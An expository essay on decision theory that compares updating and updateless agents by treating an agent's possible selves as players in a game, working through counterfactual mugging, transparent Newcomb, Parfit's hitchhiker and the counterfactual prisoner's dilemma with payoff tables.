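# How an Agent Coordinates With Its Own Possible Selves: Updating and Updateless Agents Compared

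## An agent's possible selves as players in a game

Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, while game theory studies several agents whose choices affect one another. A modelling device that dates from the 1950s joins the two by treating one agent, which does not yet know what it will observe, as a group of players, one for each possible observation. Each player chooses what the agent does if that observation occurs. Whether the players coordinate depends largely on how the agent uses evidence, and in particular on whether it updates its probabilities before comparing its options or keeps using its original ones.

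### One coin and two selves

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to an agent and asks it to choose between two actions, A and B. Each way the coin can land is a *branch*. Each branch has a *prior* probability of 1/2, the probability the agent gives it before seeing anything. The agent after seeing heads is one *self*, and the agent after seeing tails is another. A *policy* assigns an action to every possible observation, so there are four policies: A in both cases, B in both cases, A on heads with B on tails, and the reverse. Each self chooses only the action for the observation it has seen. With ten possible observations, there would be ten selves and 1,024 policies.

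None of this requires a view about personal identity. In the coin case, only one of the two selves will ever be asked to act, but what the other would have done can still matter, for instance because somebody has predicted it and acts on the prediction.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule *updates* on what it sees. It drops the branches that the observation excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. After seeing heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 1 and tails 0. (If it saw the coin through a dirty window that showed the wrong face one time in five, it would still give tails a probability of 1/5 after glimpsing heads.) An *updated self* compares policies by these new probabilities, so it ignores a policy's results in excluded branches.

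An *updateless self* that sees the same coin showing heads may act on that knowledge, but it keeps the weight of each branch at 1/2. It ranks policies by their average result over both branches, then does what the best policy prescribes for heads. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes this procedure as a calculation that depends on no input, followed by a lookup. The agent finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs, receives its input, and returns the output the mapping assigns to it.

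An updateless self still uses evidence, as a simple bet shows. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and wins $1 if it names the face showing. An updated self that sees heads is certain of heads and says "heads". An updateless self compares the four policies under the prior. Naming the face it sees wins $1 in both branches, always saying "heads" or always saying "tails" wins 50 cents on average, and naming the opposite face wins nothing. The best policy uses the observation, so the updateless self also says "heads" when it sees heads.

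### Players, payoffs and equilibria

We can describe the selves as players, a term from game theory. A *player* is whoever makes a choice in a game, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The table below has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
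| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one here is mutual defection, where a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but either could then gain by defecting.

That game contains a conflict. In a *common-interest game* there is none, because all players receive the same payoff from every outcome, and a single number per cell is enough:

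| | Tails-self: A | Tails-self: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads-self: A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Heads-self: B** | 0 | 1 |

Both selves want the payoff of 2, but the game has two Nash equilibria: both choose A, or both choose B. The second is worse, but like the first, it is an equilibrium because neither self gains by switching alone. If the tails-self is going to choose B, the heads-self gets 1 by choosing B and 0 by choosing A. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a game of this form and lets the larger payoff grow without limit, and both choosing B remains an equilibrium throughout.

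A *coordination problem* arises when a game has several equilibria and each player's best choice depends on which equilibrium the others are heading for. In the purest case, two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs favour neither side. Players with a common interest do not always face this problem. If the four numbers in the second table, read row by row, were 3, 2, 1 and 0, A would be the better choice for each self whatever the other did.

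A single agent can be stuck at the 1 because of an assumption in what game theorists call the multiselves approach. *Imperfect-Recall Games* states the assumption: a player at one decision point has no influence over what she chooses at her other decision points. She therefore takes those choices as given and picks the best reply to them, as she would with a stranger's choices.

### Where the model comes from

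The many-selves picture entered economics through the study of saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each pleasure by its distance from the present, so that the weights shift as time passes. Strotz showed that a consumer who is free to reconsider is sure to keep to the original plan only if each further year of delay takes the same percentage off the value of a pleasure. Otherwise, the person of 1957 may want to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 differently from how the person of 1956 had planned. Strotz called this an "intertemporal tussle" and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared it to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides an estate's income each year and then dies. The brothers all care about one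 another, but in differing degrees, so control keeps passing to someone with different favourites.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an everyday example of this pattern, in which someone consistently plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence as each chance to save comes near. She prefers the larger, later reward until the smaller one is close at hand.

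Strotz's selves differ in their tastes, whereas the two selves of the coin differ in what they have seen. Strotz deliberately left risk and uncertainty out of his basic model, so his consumer learns nothing along the way. The consumer departs from his plan because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function", and Strotz expressly denied that new knowledge was the cause. The heads-self and the tails-self have the same tastes, and both place the same value on a given sum of money in a given branch.

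The heads-self and the tails-self also have no order in time, so neither can bind the other or leave it a message. Only the agent before the toss could have bound both. Strotz's consumer, by contrast, acts before his later selves and so can bind them at a price, for example through a savings plan with penalties for withdrawal.

Game theory has a closer model, now called the agent form of a game. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) describes the standard picture of a game played in steps as a tree in which every point before the end belongs to one player, who picks one of the branches leading on. Points that a player cannot tell apart when choosing make up an *information set*, which corresponds to what this terminology calls an observation. In 1953 Harold Kuhn suggested imagining a separate agent at each information set, but he gave the idea little weight. *Kuhn's Equivalence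 Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) points out that he introduced these agents to "personalize the interpretation" and defined his central notion, perfect recall, so that it did not need them.

The usual table of a game, which lists whole strategies against whole strategies, does not show whether a player would behave sensibly at points that the play never reaches. Reinhard Selten therefore introduced an "agent normal form" as a more adequate representation in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014) defines this form as having one agent for each information set. Each agent chooses among the actions available there and receives the expected payoff of the player to whom the information set belongs. If the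 original problem has only one player, all the agents receive that player's payoff, so the agent form is a common-interest game.

The device is still in use. In *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), Heymann and colleagues split every agent into separate "incarnations", one per information set, and connect this with the view that an agent, by definition, should act only once. They build on a control theory model that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1971. The model starts with the agents and does not require the order of events to be specified. In their examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, may belong to one player or to two, and the same mathematics describes what each can know. The model suits the coin example well because its two selves never act one after the other.

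*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) traces another interpretation to John Isbell, who in 1957 treated a single forgetful player as an organisation whose members share one preference, hold different posts and cannot communicate. The paper also reports a dispute over exactly what a self controls. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver who comes to two identical-looking exits and cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Her payoff is 0 if she takes the first exit, 4 if she takes the second and 1 if she drives past both. Her best plan at the start is to continue with probability 2/3 at any exit, but when she reaches an exit she may calculate that a different probability is better, even though she has learned nothing new. Robert Aumann and others answered that she controls only her present action,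 and Itzhak Gilboa rewrote the problem with two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. The problem arises because the same observation can occur twice on one drive. In the coin case each observation occurs at most once in a branch, so it is straightforward to assign each choice to one self.

John Harsanyi reached a similar idea in his 1967 and 1968 papers on games whose players do not know one another's payoffs or information, such as auctions. He called everything a player privately knows that player's *type*. In his model, chance draws the types from a prior, and each player learns its own type and updates its probabilities on it. A bidder who might value a painting at $10 or at $20 thus has two types. Only one of them is real, but the analyst needs a bid for both, because the rival bidders cannot tell which one they face and must take both possible bids into account. Harsanyi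 also described a version, which he credited to Selten, in which each type is a separate player.

Types resemble agents in the agent form but have different payoffs. An agent receives its player's expected payoff under the prior, while a type maximises its expected payoff given what it already knows, as an updated self does. The difference doesn't change the best bid in an ordinary auction, because the $20 type's bid takes effect only when the bidder is that type. Game theorists have therefore had little reason to dwell on it.

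### Updateless decision theory

The proposal to do without conditioning developed on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality. Wei Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), partly as a guess at a theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had announced but not yet published. Dai pictured the agent as a program whose input is all its memories and sensory data and whose output is its decision. Given its input, the agent compares what would follow from each possible output across all the worlds it cares about. It doesn't set any world's probability to zero, but worlds that its output doesn't affect make no difference to the comparison.

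Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. If the prediction is accurate, an agent with a policy of paying ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses has $100 either way. Dai's agent follows the policy with the higher average, so it pays even after seeing heads.

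In another of his examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored for accuracy. The best rule is to give red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities, but the agent reaches them without updating, because a prediction made after a given run of draws is scored only in the worlds where that run occurs.

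The name "updateless decision theory" came later, and in February 2010 Dai amended the theory so that the agent selects a whole policy instead of a single action. LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, presents it as an answer to dynamic inconsistency, which occurs when an agent would commit itself beforehand to something that it refuses to do when the time comes. Strotz's consumer is inconsistent in this way, and discounting at a constant rate would remove the inconsistency. It would not help an updating agent that faces Omega, because that agent's inconsistency doesn't come from how it weighs sooner against later.

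Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, has divided what the theory attempts into two tasks. The first is to coordinate an agent's instances in alternative situations. The second is to keep the agent from losing interest in a branch as soon as an observation contradicts it. Nesov doubted that a single method should do both. He compared the theory's way of coordinating to getting cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma by making the players identical, which fails if the instances have different amounts of computing power or different problems to solve. In his view, the instances should share a fixed definition of what they value and otherwise deal with one another as unrelated agents would, though he admitted he was thoroughly confused about how to supply one. The coin example shows that an agent can accomplish the second task without the first. Selves that both judge by the prior still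 care about both branches, but they can end up at the 1 in the table when a 2 was available. If each has instead written off the other's branch, they may want different policies because they are trying to achieve different things.

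## How updating gives each self an objective of its own

The two selves in the coin example have the same tastes, but they can rank the same policies differently once they update. A little algebra shows where this difference comes from, how large it can be, and in which problems it changes what the agent does.

### Splitting the shared objective

Write w for a branch, P(w) for its prior probability and p for a policy. U(w, p) is the utility that the agent gets in branch w if it follows policy p. The *shared objective* is the policy's expected utility under the prior:

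V(p) = Σ_w P(w) U(w, p)

The sum runs over all branches. An updateless self maximises V whatever it has seen.

Let P(x) be the prior probability of seeing x. An updated self that has seen x replaces P(w) with P(w|x), which is P(w)/P(x) in the branches where x occurs and zero elsewhere. It then maximises its *branch objective*:

V_x(p) = Σ_w P(w|x) U(w, p)

Suppose that exactly one observation occurs in each branch. Multiplying V_x by P(x) undoes the division and restores the prior weights of the branches where x occurs. Doing this for every observation covers each branch once, so the branch objectives add up to the shared one:

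V(p) = Σ_x P(x) V_x(p)

In game theory, *Bayesian open games* (2019) distinguishes three points at which a player might evaluate a strategy: *ex ante*, when nobody's type is known, *interim*, when each player knows only its own type, and *ex post*, when everyone knows all the types. V corresponds to a single player's ex ante utility and V_x to its interim utility, and ex ante utility is likewise a weighted sum of interim utilities.

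The dirty window from the coin example gives a numerical check. The window shows the wrong face one time in five, and the agent wins $1 for naming the true face. A branch now consists of a face and a glimpse. If the agent always says "heads", it wins 80 cents on average after glimpsing heads and 20 cents after glimpsing tails. Each glimpse has probability 1/2, so V is half of 80 cents plus half of 20 cents, or 50 cents. If the agent names the face it glimpses, both branch objectives are 80 cents, and so is V.

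There is another way to write V_x, and it explains why updating resembles a change of tastes. Take a utility function U_x that equals U in every branch where x occurs and equals 0 in every other branch. Its expected value under the *prior* is

Σ_w P(w) U_x(w, p) = P(x) V_x(p).

If P(x) is the same positive number for every policy, multiplying by it doesn't change how the policies rank. A self that has updated on x therefore ranks policies exactly as an updateless self with utility function U_x would. U_x could assign any constant, not just 0, to the branches that x excludes, because the policies would still not differ there.

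In this sense updated selves have "effectively different utility functions". They all start from the same U and would agree about the value of a particular outcome in a particular branch. They disagree about whole policies because each has flattened a different part of U. The algebra doesn't determine whether the heads-self has changed its beliefs about tails or stopped caring about it, which is a philosophical question.

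### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* presents the original version of the problem that Wei Dai used, with heads and tails swapped, to illustrate his theory. In Nesov's version, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed.

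The agent has one choice to make, so there are two policies to compare:

| | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads branch (prior 1/2)** | +$10,000 | $0 |
| **Tails branch (prior 1/2)** | −$100 | $0 |
| **V, the shared objective** | +$4,950 | $0 |

Only one branch belongs to each observation, so the first two rows are also the branch objectives of the heads-self and the tails-self. The heads-self ranks paying above refusing by $10,000, and the tails-self ranks it below refusing by $100. Half of 10,000 minus half of 100 gives the 4,950 in the last row. (Dai's agent starts with $100 in hand, which adds $100 to both policies and leaves the gap between them unchanged.)

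The heads-self wants the agent to have a policy of paying, but only the tails-self can act on that policy, and it would lose $100 by doing so. If the agent updates, the tails-self refuses, and the agent's prior expected gain is zero. If the agent does not update, the tails-self still knows that the coin landed tails, but it pays because the prior expected gain is $4,950 from paying and $0 from refusing.

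The updated tails-self would refuse to pay however large the prize was. Even if Omega offered a million dollars on heads, V_tails for paying would still be −$100, because that self gives no weight to the branch where the prize appears. With a $10,000 prize, a tails-self that kept a weight of λ on heads and 1 − λ on tails would pay if 10,000λ exceeded 100(1 − λ), which happens when λ is greater than 1/101, or just under 1 percent. With a $101 prize, λ would have to be almost one half.

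The divergence also arises with an imperfect predictor. Suppose that Omega forecasts the agent's choice correctly with probability r, and pays on heads whenever it forecasts that the agent would pay on tails. Under V, paying is then worth 5,000(2r − 1) − 50 dollars more than refusing. The updateless self therefore pays whenever r is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than a coin toss, while the updated tails-self refuses whatever the value of r.

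Before the toss, even an updating agent maximises V, because it has seen nothing to update on. Its dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between V beforehand and V_tails afterwards. Nesov observes that an agent with advance notice could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega. The tails-self would then pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. His set-up rules this out because the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that Omega will never return, and that the coin lands the same way in practically all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics posit. These conditions leave the tails-self no reason to pay within its own branch, such as a reputation to protect.

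The recommendation to pay still depends on the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduced "No-mega", a predictor who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose a box releases No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − q) dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000q dollars, so V favours paying only if q is below about 33 percent. An updateless self that meets Omega still counts the branches with No-mega, so it keeps its $100 if q is above that threshold.

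Another objection is that the table includes the $10,000 in the value of paying, although the agent does not bring it about. On heads the agent does nothing, and it gets the money only because Omega's forecast matches its policy. If we hold the forecast fixed and vary the policy, paying costs $100 on tails and changes nothing on heads, so it is worth −$50 even under the prior. In an interview transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the researcher Paul Christiano separates this issue from updating. He places decision theories on two axes, according to whether they update and whether they consider only what an act causes or also what it is evidence for. V and V_x differ on the updating axis. Both take U(w, p) as given, and in this problem U(w, p) includes Omega's response to the policy.

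### When updating does no harm

Most decisions involve nothing like Omega. For example, whether an agent carries an umbrella under a grey sky does not affect what would have happened under a blue one. A problem is *separable* if what a self does affects only the branches where that self's observation occurs. If each branch also contains only one observation, U(w, p) depends only on the action that p assigns to the observation in w, so V_x(p) depends only on the action at x.

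The shared objective V is a sum of terms P(x)V_x, and each term contains one action that appears in no other term. Maximising each term therefore maximises the sum. If each self maximises its own V_x, their combined policy maximises V, even though they don't consult one another or know what the others will do.

The $1 bet on a clearly visible coin has this structure:

| Policy | V_heads | V_tails | V |
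|---|---|---|---|
| **Name the face shown** | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| **Always say "heads"** | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| **Always say "tails"** | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| **Name the other face** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two selves still rank the policies differently. The heads-self is indifferent between the first and second, and the tails-self is indifferent between the first and third. But neither self cares what the other does, so the difference doesn't affect behaviour. An agent that faces only problems like this one loses nothing by updating.

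The agent gains from seeing the coin, because if it had to name a face first, it could expect no more than 50 cents. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates and then chooses, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. This holds for separable problems because, in the formula, picking the best action for each x separately does at least as well as picking one action for all of them. Counterfactual mugging reverses the result. An updating agent that had to answer Omega without learning how the coin fell would agree to pay and would expect to gain $4,950. Showing it the coin first reduces that expected gain to zero.

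*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, by LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, extends the harmless cases to agents that move more than once. If the agent forgets nothing and chance is the only other source of events, it can start from its last possible move, find the best action there by updating, and work backwards to the first. AlephNeil adds that this is easier still when utility is the sum of amounts earned at each move, because the agent can then treat each observation as a separate problem. Strictly, this also requires that no move alters what later moves can earn. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as updateless choice restricted to single-player games with perfect recall.

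Harsanyi's games of incomplete information also belong here, although they contain several players. Suppose that the bidder with two types is equally likely to value the painting at $20 or $10, and that she may bid $7 or $13. The rival bids $6 or $12 with equal probability. If the painting is worth $20 to her, a $13 bid always wins and earns $7, while a $7 bid wins half the time and earns $6.50 on average. If it is worth $10, a $13 bid loses $3 and a $7 bid earns $1.50 on average. Once she knows her type, she will bid $13 if she values the painting at $20 and $7 if she values it at $10. If she had planned in advance, she would have compared four policies, worth $4.25, $4, $2 and $1.75 on average, and the best one has her make the same two bids.

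The agreement depends on holding the rival's bids fixed, as a Nash equilibrium does. A change in the $10 type's bid then cannot alter how the rival behaves towards the $20 type. If the rival could read her entire plan and adjust to it, one type's bid could affect how the rival bids against the other, and the plan that is best in advance might no longer be the one each type prefers.

Whether the selves agree with the original plan also depends on the players' attitude to risk. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) notes that ex ante and interim equilibria coincide in the standard setting, where players are risk-neutral, but that under more general risk preferences a player's evaluations before and after learning her type can be inconsistent. Suppose that an agent values a prospect at the average of its worst half. It gets $10 if a coin lands heads. On tails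 it chooses between a sure $4 and a second coin toss for $10 or nothing. After seeing tails it prefers the sure $4, because the worst half of the gamble is nothing. Before the first toss it prefers the gamble, because the worst half of its overall prospects would then be an equal mix of $0 and $10, which averages $5, compared with $4 if it plans to take the sure amount. No predictor is involved, and no action affects the other branch. The selves disagree with the plan because this rule, unlike expected utility, does not value a prospect as the probability-weighted sum of its values in each branch.

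Some departures from expected utility leave the agreement intact. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) proves that ex ante and interim equilibria are equivalent for risk-averse players if the ex ante risk measure is strictly monotonic. Roughly, this means that a plan must count as better overall whenever it improves the outcome for any type that might occur, other things equal. A player who judged a plan only by its worst-off type would violate this condition, because she could count a plan as optimal even if it gave every other type a poor action which that type would want to change. Expected utility meets the condition because every P(x) in the sum is positive.

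### What links the branches

Separability fails in counterfactual mugging because the payoff on heads depends on a prediction of what the tails-self would do. U(heads, p) therefore depends on an entry of the policy that the heads branch never uses. This makes V_heads depend on the tails-self's action, so V includes an effect of that action that V_tails omits.

This can happen even when the other party has no special foresight and only knows the agent's habits. If a poker player never bets on a weak hand, observant opponents will fold whenever she bets on a strong one. How she plays weak hands therefore affects what she wins with strong ones, so she will misjudge the value of a bluff if she considers each hand by itself.

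Copying breaks the assumption that each branch contains only one observation. If the agent is duplicated and each copy wakes in a room of a different colour, the branch contains two selves. Its payoff may depend on both their actions, in which case V_red is no longer a function of the action in the red room alone. The terms P(x)V_x also no longer add up to V, because their sum counts this branch twice, once for each observation. A branch with copies in rooms of nine different colours would count nine times. Selves that each maximise their own V_x can then give too much weight to what is good in branches with more copies.

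A predictor can make its prediction by copying the agent. AlephNeil argues that a game with a predictor is equivalent to one in which the same player, with the same information, also makes the predictor's move. In the equivalent version of counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega creates a copy of the agent, asks it for $100 and pays out according to its answer. An agent asked for $100 can then no longer infer that the coin landed tails, since Omega makes the same request in both branches. Conditioning on the request excludes nothing, so the branch objective equals V and paying is worth $4,950 even to a self that updates. The equivalence depends on contested premises, including that a person and a functionally identical automaton do not differ in principle. If Omega can work out the answer without creating anyone who hears the question, the branch objective still differs from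 V.

An agent who forgets can make the same observation twice in one branch, as happens to the absent-minded driver. With her payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, V is 4c(1 − c) + c² if she continues with probability c at any exit, and her best plan of c = 2/3 is worth 4/3. Every possible drive reaches the first exit, so learning that she is at an exit rules out no branch and gives her no reason to change her plan. The difficulty starts when she asks which exit she has reached. Under her plan, she expects to visit the first exit once and the second 2/3 of a time, which suggests a probability of 3/5 that she is at the first. If she keeps that probability fixed and chooses c afresh, she gets c = 1/3. She has double-counted the drives that reach both exits, much as the copies did with their shared branch.

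### When the policy decides what the agent sees

In counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines which self exists, so P(x) is 1/2 for both observations under any policy. In other problems, the policy influences what the agent observes. One example is the transparent Newcomb problem, which Abram Demski examines in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a comparison of causal, evidential and updateless decision theory.

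The agent faces two glass boxes, a small one containing $100 and a large one containing either $1,000 or nothing. It may take both or only the large one. Beforehand, Omega perfectly simulates the agent facing two full boxes. Omega then puts $1,000 in the real large box if the simulated agent takes only the large box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both.

An agent that would leave the small box when both are full gets $1,000. An agent that would take both never sees two full boxes in reality, because it finds the large box empty and gets only $100. Yet a self that sees $1,100 through the glass may reason that the money is already there, and that leaving the small box would just lose it $100.

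Under a perfect predictor, P(full) is 1 for one policy and 0 for the other, and V_full for the policy of taking both would require dividing by zero. Letting Omega err one time in ten makes every quantity well defined. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes when the large one is empty:

| Policy when both boxes are full | Probability of seeing them full | V_full | V_empty | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
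| **Take only the large box** | 0.9 | $1,000 | $100 | $910 |
| **Take both** | 0.1 | $1,100 | $100 | $200 |

The self that sees two full boxes does better under the second policy, and the self that sees an empty box does equally well under both. The second policy is still worse by $710, because it makes the better observation rare. The decomposition survives only if its weights depend on the policy:

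V(p) = Σ_x P(x|p) V_x(p)

A policy can now raise V by improving the results after an observation or by making a favourable observation more likely. Updated selves that maximise their own V_x ignore the weights.

Such situations are common in ordinary life, where people decide what to offer or tell someone partly by how they expect that person to behave. Christiano gives the example of a secret told in confidence. Passing it on may do some good, but somebody known to pass on secrets would never have been told it. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a starker case. A driver who can read the hitchhiker's intentions will take him out of the desert only if he is going to pay on arrival. AlephNeil assigns rescue a value of 10, payment a cost of 1 and staying in the desert a value of 0. Once the hitchhiker has arrived, not paying is worth 10 and paying is worth 9, but the policy of not paying is worth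 0, because the driver would have left him in the desert.

When P(x) varies with the policy, V_x also stops being equivalent to a utility function that is zero outside x. In the table, V_full ranks taking both boxes first, at $1,100 to $1,000. Weighting these payoffs by each policy's prior probability of a full box, and counting all other outcomes as zero, reverses the order: taking both gets 0.1 × 1,100 = 110, and taking only the large box gets 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The reversal depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 1,200 from every payoff doesn't change an ordinary agent's preferences, but with outcomes outside x still at zero, the weighted figures become −10 for taking both and −180 for taking only the large box, so taking both ranks first again. To care only about the branches where x occurs, an agent would therefore have to decide how good or bad it is for x not to occur.

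Conditioning can also lead an agent to pay for a useless button. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent $1,000,000 on heads and nothing on tails. Omega may then offer it a button that costs $1 to press and does nothing. On heads, Omega offers the button only if it predicts that the agent will press it, and on tails only if it predicts that the agent won't. Once offered the button, an agent whose policy is to press can be sure the coin landed heads and values its position at $999,999, while one whose policy is not to press can be sure it landed tails and values its position at zero. An agent that updates separately for each policy before comparing them will therefore press, as though pressing could determine how the coin landed. But the policy affects only when the button appears and whether the agent loses a dollar, so under V pressing is worth $499,999.50 and not pressing is worth $500,000.

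The agent could avoid this mistake by fixing one probability for heads and using it to compare both actions. Pressing then costs $1 whichever way the coin landed, so the agent doesn't press. But to get that probability, it needs a prior estimate of which policy it follows, because an agent that presses and an agent that doesn't should draw opposite conclusions from seeing the button. The same method also leads the agent in front of two full glass boxes to take both.

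Experience may not correct such an agent either. Demski considers one that learns from repeated rounds of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. It sees two full boxes only in rounds when it goes on to take the large one alone, so it never sees what happens when it takes both full boxes. It can therefore hold almost any belief about how good or bad that would be, and nothing it sees in those rounds will contradict it. The missing evidence lies in the other rounds, where the agent would have taken both full boxes and so finds the large one empty.

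## The conflicts that arise between updated selves

When a problem is not separable, one self's action can change the payoff in a branch where another self acts. With a fair coin and two actions for each self, there are four policies. Each updated self ranks them by the payoff in its own branch, while updateless selves rank them by V, the average of the two payoffs.

Suppose one self changes its action while the other keeps its own. The change adds d to the payoff in the first self's branch and e to the payoff in the other branch. An updated self wants the change if d is positive, but V rises if d + e is positive. Economists call an effect like e an externality because it falls on someone other than the person choosing. In a separable problem e is always zero, so the two tests agree. They give opposite answers only if d and e have opposite signs and e is larger in magnitude. When the tails-self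 pays in counterfactual mugging, for example, d is −100 and e is 10,000.

This test covers one self changing its action alone. The selves can also disagree about which combination of actions would be best to adopt together. The kind of conflict they have depends on how the payoffs vary across all four policies.

### Aligned interests

*Updateless Decision Theory* describes a problem in which someone tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and lets the agent choose between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

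| Policy | V_heads | V_tails | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both selves choose $20** | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| **Both selves choose $10** | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| **The selves choose differently** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This problem is far from separable, since either self can eliminate the other's payoff. But d and e are always equal, because a mismatch costs the same in both branches. Both branch objectives therefore equal V, and the updated selves play the same common-interest game as updateless selves. Updating creates no conflict here, but it also doesn't remove the coordination problem, because both selves choosing $10 is still an equilibrium.

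The two selves can agree even if their payoffs differ. If every payoff were a hundred times larger on tails, they would still rank the policies in the same order.

In this game the agent should ignore which face it sees, since the best policy is to choose $20 either way. People sometimes have reason to ignore information that is more useful than a coin flip. A commenter on *has anyone solved psykoshs nonanthropic problem* imagines going to meet a friend at a pizzeria and noticing a better-looking one two blocks away. The friend doesn't know about the second pizzeria, so anyone who cares more about eating together than about the food goes to the first.

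### Agreement on matching, disagreement on which match

In this invented example, each self chooses a or b, and the agent again gets nothing if the two choices differ. If both choose a, the agent gets $30 on heads and $10 on tails. If both choose b, it gets $10 on heads and $20 on tails.

| Policy | V_heads | V_tails | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both selves choose a** | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| **Both selves choose b** | $10 | $20 | $15 |
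| **The selves choose differently** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both updated selves want to choose the same option, but the heads-self prefers a and the tails-self prefers b. Game theorists call this pattern the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend an evening together but prefer different activities. Updateless selves both prefer a, because it is worth $20 on average, compared with $15 for b.

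Both ways of matching are equilibria for the updated selves. If the tails-self expects the heads-self to choose a, it will also choose a and get $10, since it would otherwise get nothing. The best policy therefore remains stable after updating, but the updated selves have no common reason to expect it. If each chooses its own favourite, or each chooses the other's, their choices differ and the agent gets nothing.

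The selves could also randomise. In the game's third equilibrium, the heads-self chooses a with probability 2/3 and the tails-self chooses a with probability 1/4. These probabilities leave each self indifferent between its two actions. The selves then choose the same action with probability 5/12, and V is about $7.08, less than half what the agent would get if both selves chose b.

Changing the coin's odds doesn't affect this dispute, because each updated self is already certain how the coin landed. The odds do affect V. If heads has probability h, both choosing a is worth 10 + 20h dollars and both choosing b is worth 20 − 10h dollars, so a is better whenever h is above 1/3. Updateless selves that share a prior of 1/4 for heads would both favour b, and the heads-self would choose it even after seeing heads.

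### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In counterfactual mugging, only one self is asked to make a sacrifice. A commenter on *has anyone solved psykoshs nonanthropic problem* restates it with two people who do not care about each other's welfare. A coin flip picks one of them, who may give up $100 so that the other receives $10,000. A selfish person will refuse once picked, although both would have gained on average if whoever was picked always paid.

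Chris Leong and cousin_it, both LessWrong contributors, independently thought of a symmetrical version in which both selves face such a request. Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates this original version and also presents a refined one. In the original, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells the agent how it landed. Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the opposite result.

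| Policy | V_heads | V_tails | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both selves pay** | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| **Only the heads-self pays** | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| **Only the tails-self pays** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Both selves refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The heads-self and the tails-self are each $100 better off in their own branch if they refuse to pay, whatever the other does. Refusing is therefore the *dominant* action for updated selves, so both refuse and the agent gets nothing. Under V, each payment costs $100 in one branch and brings in $10,000 in the other, so it adds $4,950 whether or not the other self pays. Paying is therefore the dominant action for updateless selves, so both pay and the agent gets $9,900.

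The game has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter on Psy-Kosh's problem gives a version with no coin or predictor. Jimmy can take one piece of chocolate for himself or have three pieces given to Jenny, and she has the same choice about him. If both give, each gets three pieces, and if both take, each gets one. If only one gives, the taker gets four pieces and the giver gets none. The heads-self and the tails-self are in the same position as Jimmy and Jenny, except that they have the same tastes and are possible versions of one agent.

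In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses to pay is $100 richer than one that pays in the branch where Omega asks. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always pays gets $9,900 and one that always refuses gets $0, whichever way the coin lands, so the comparison between the two policies doesn't depend on the prior.

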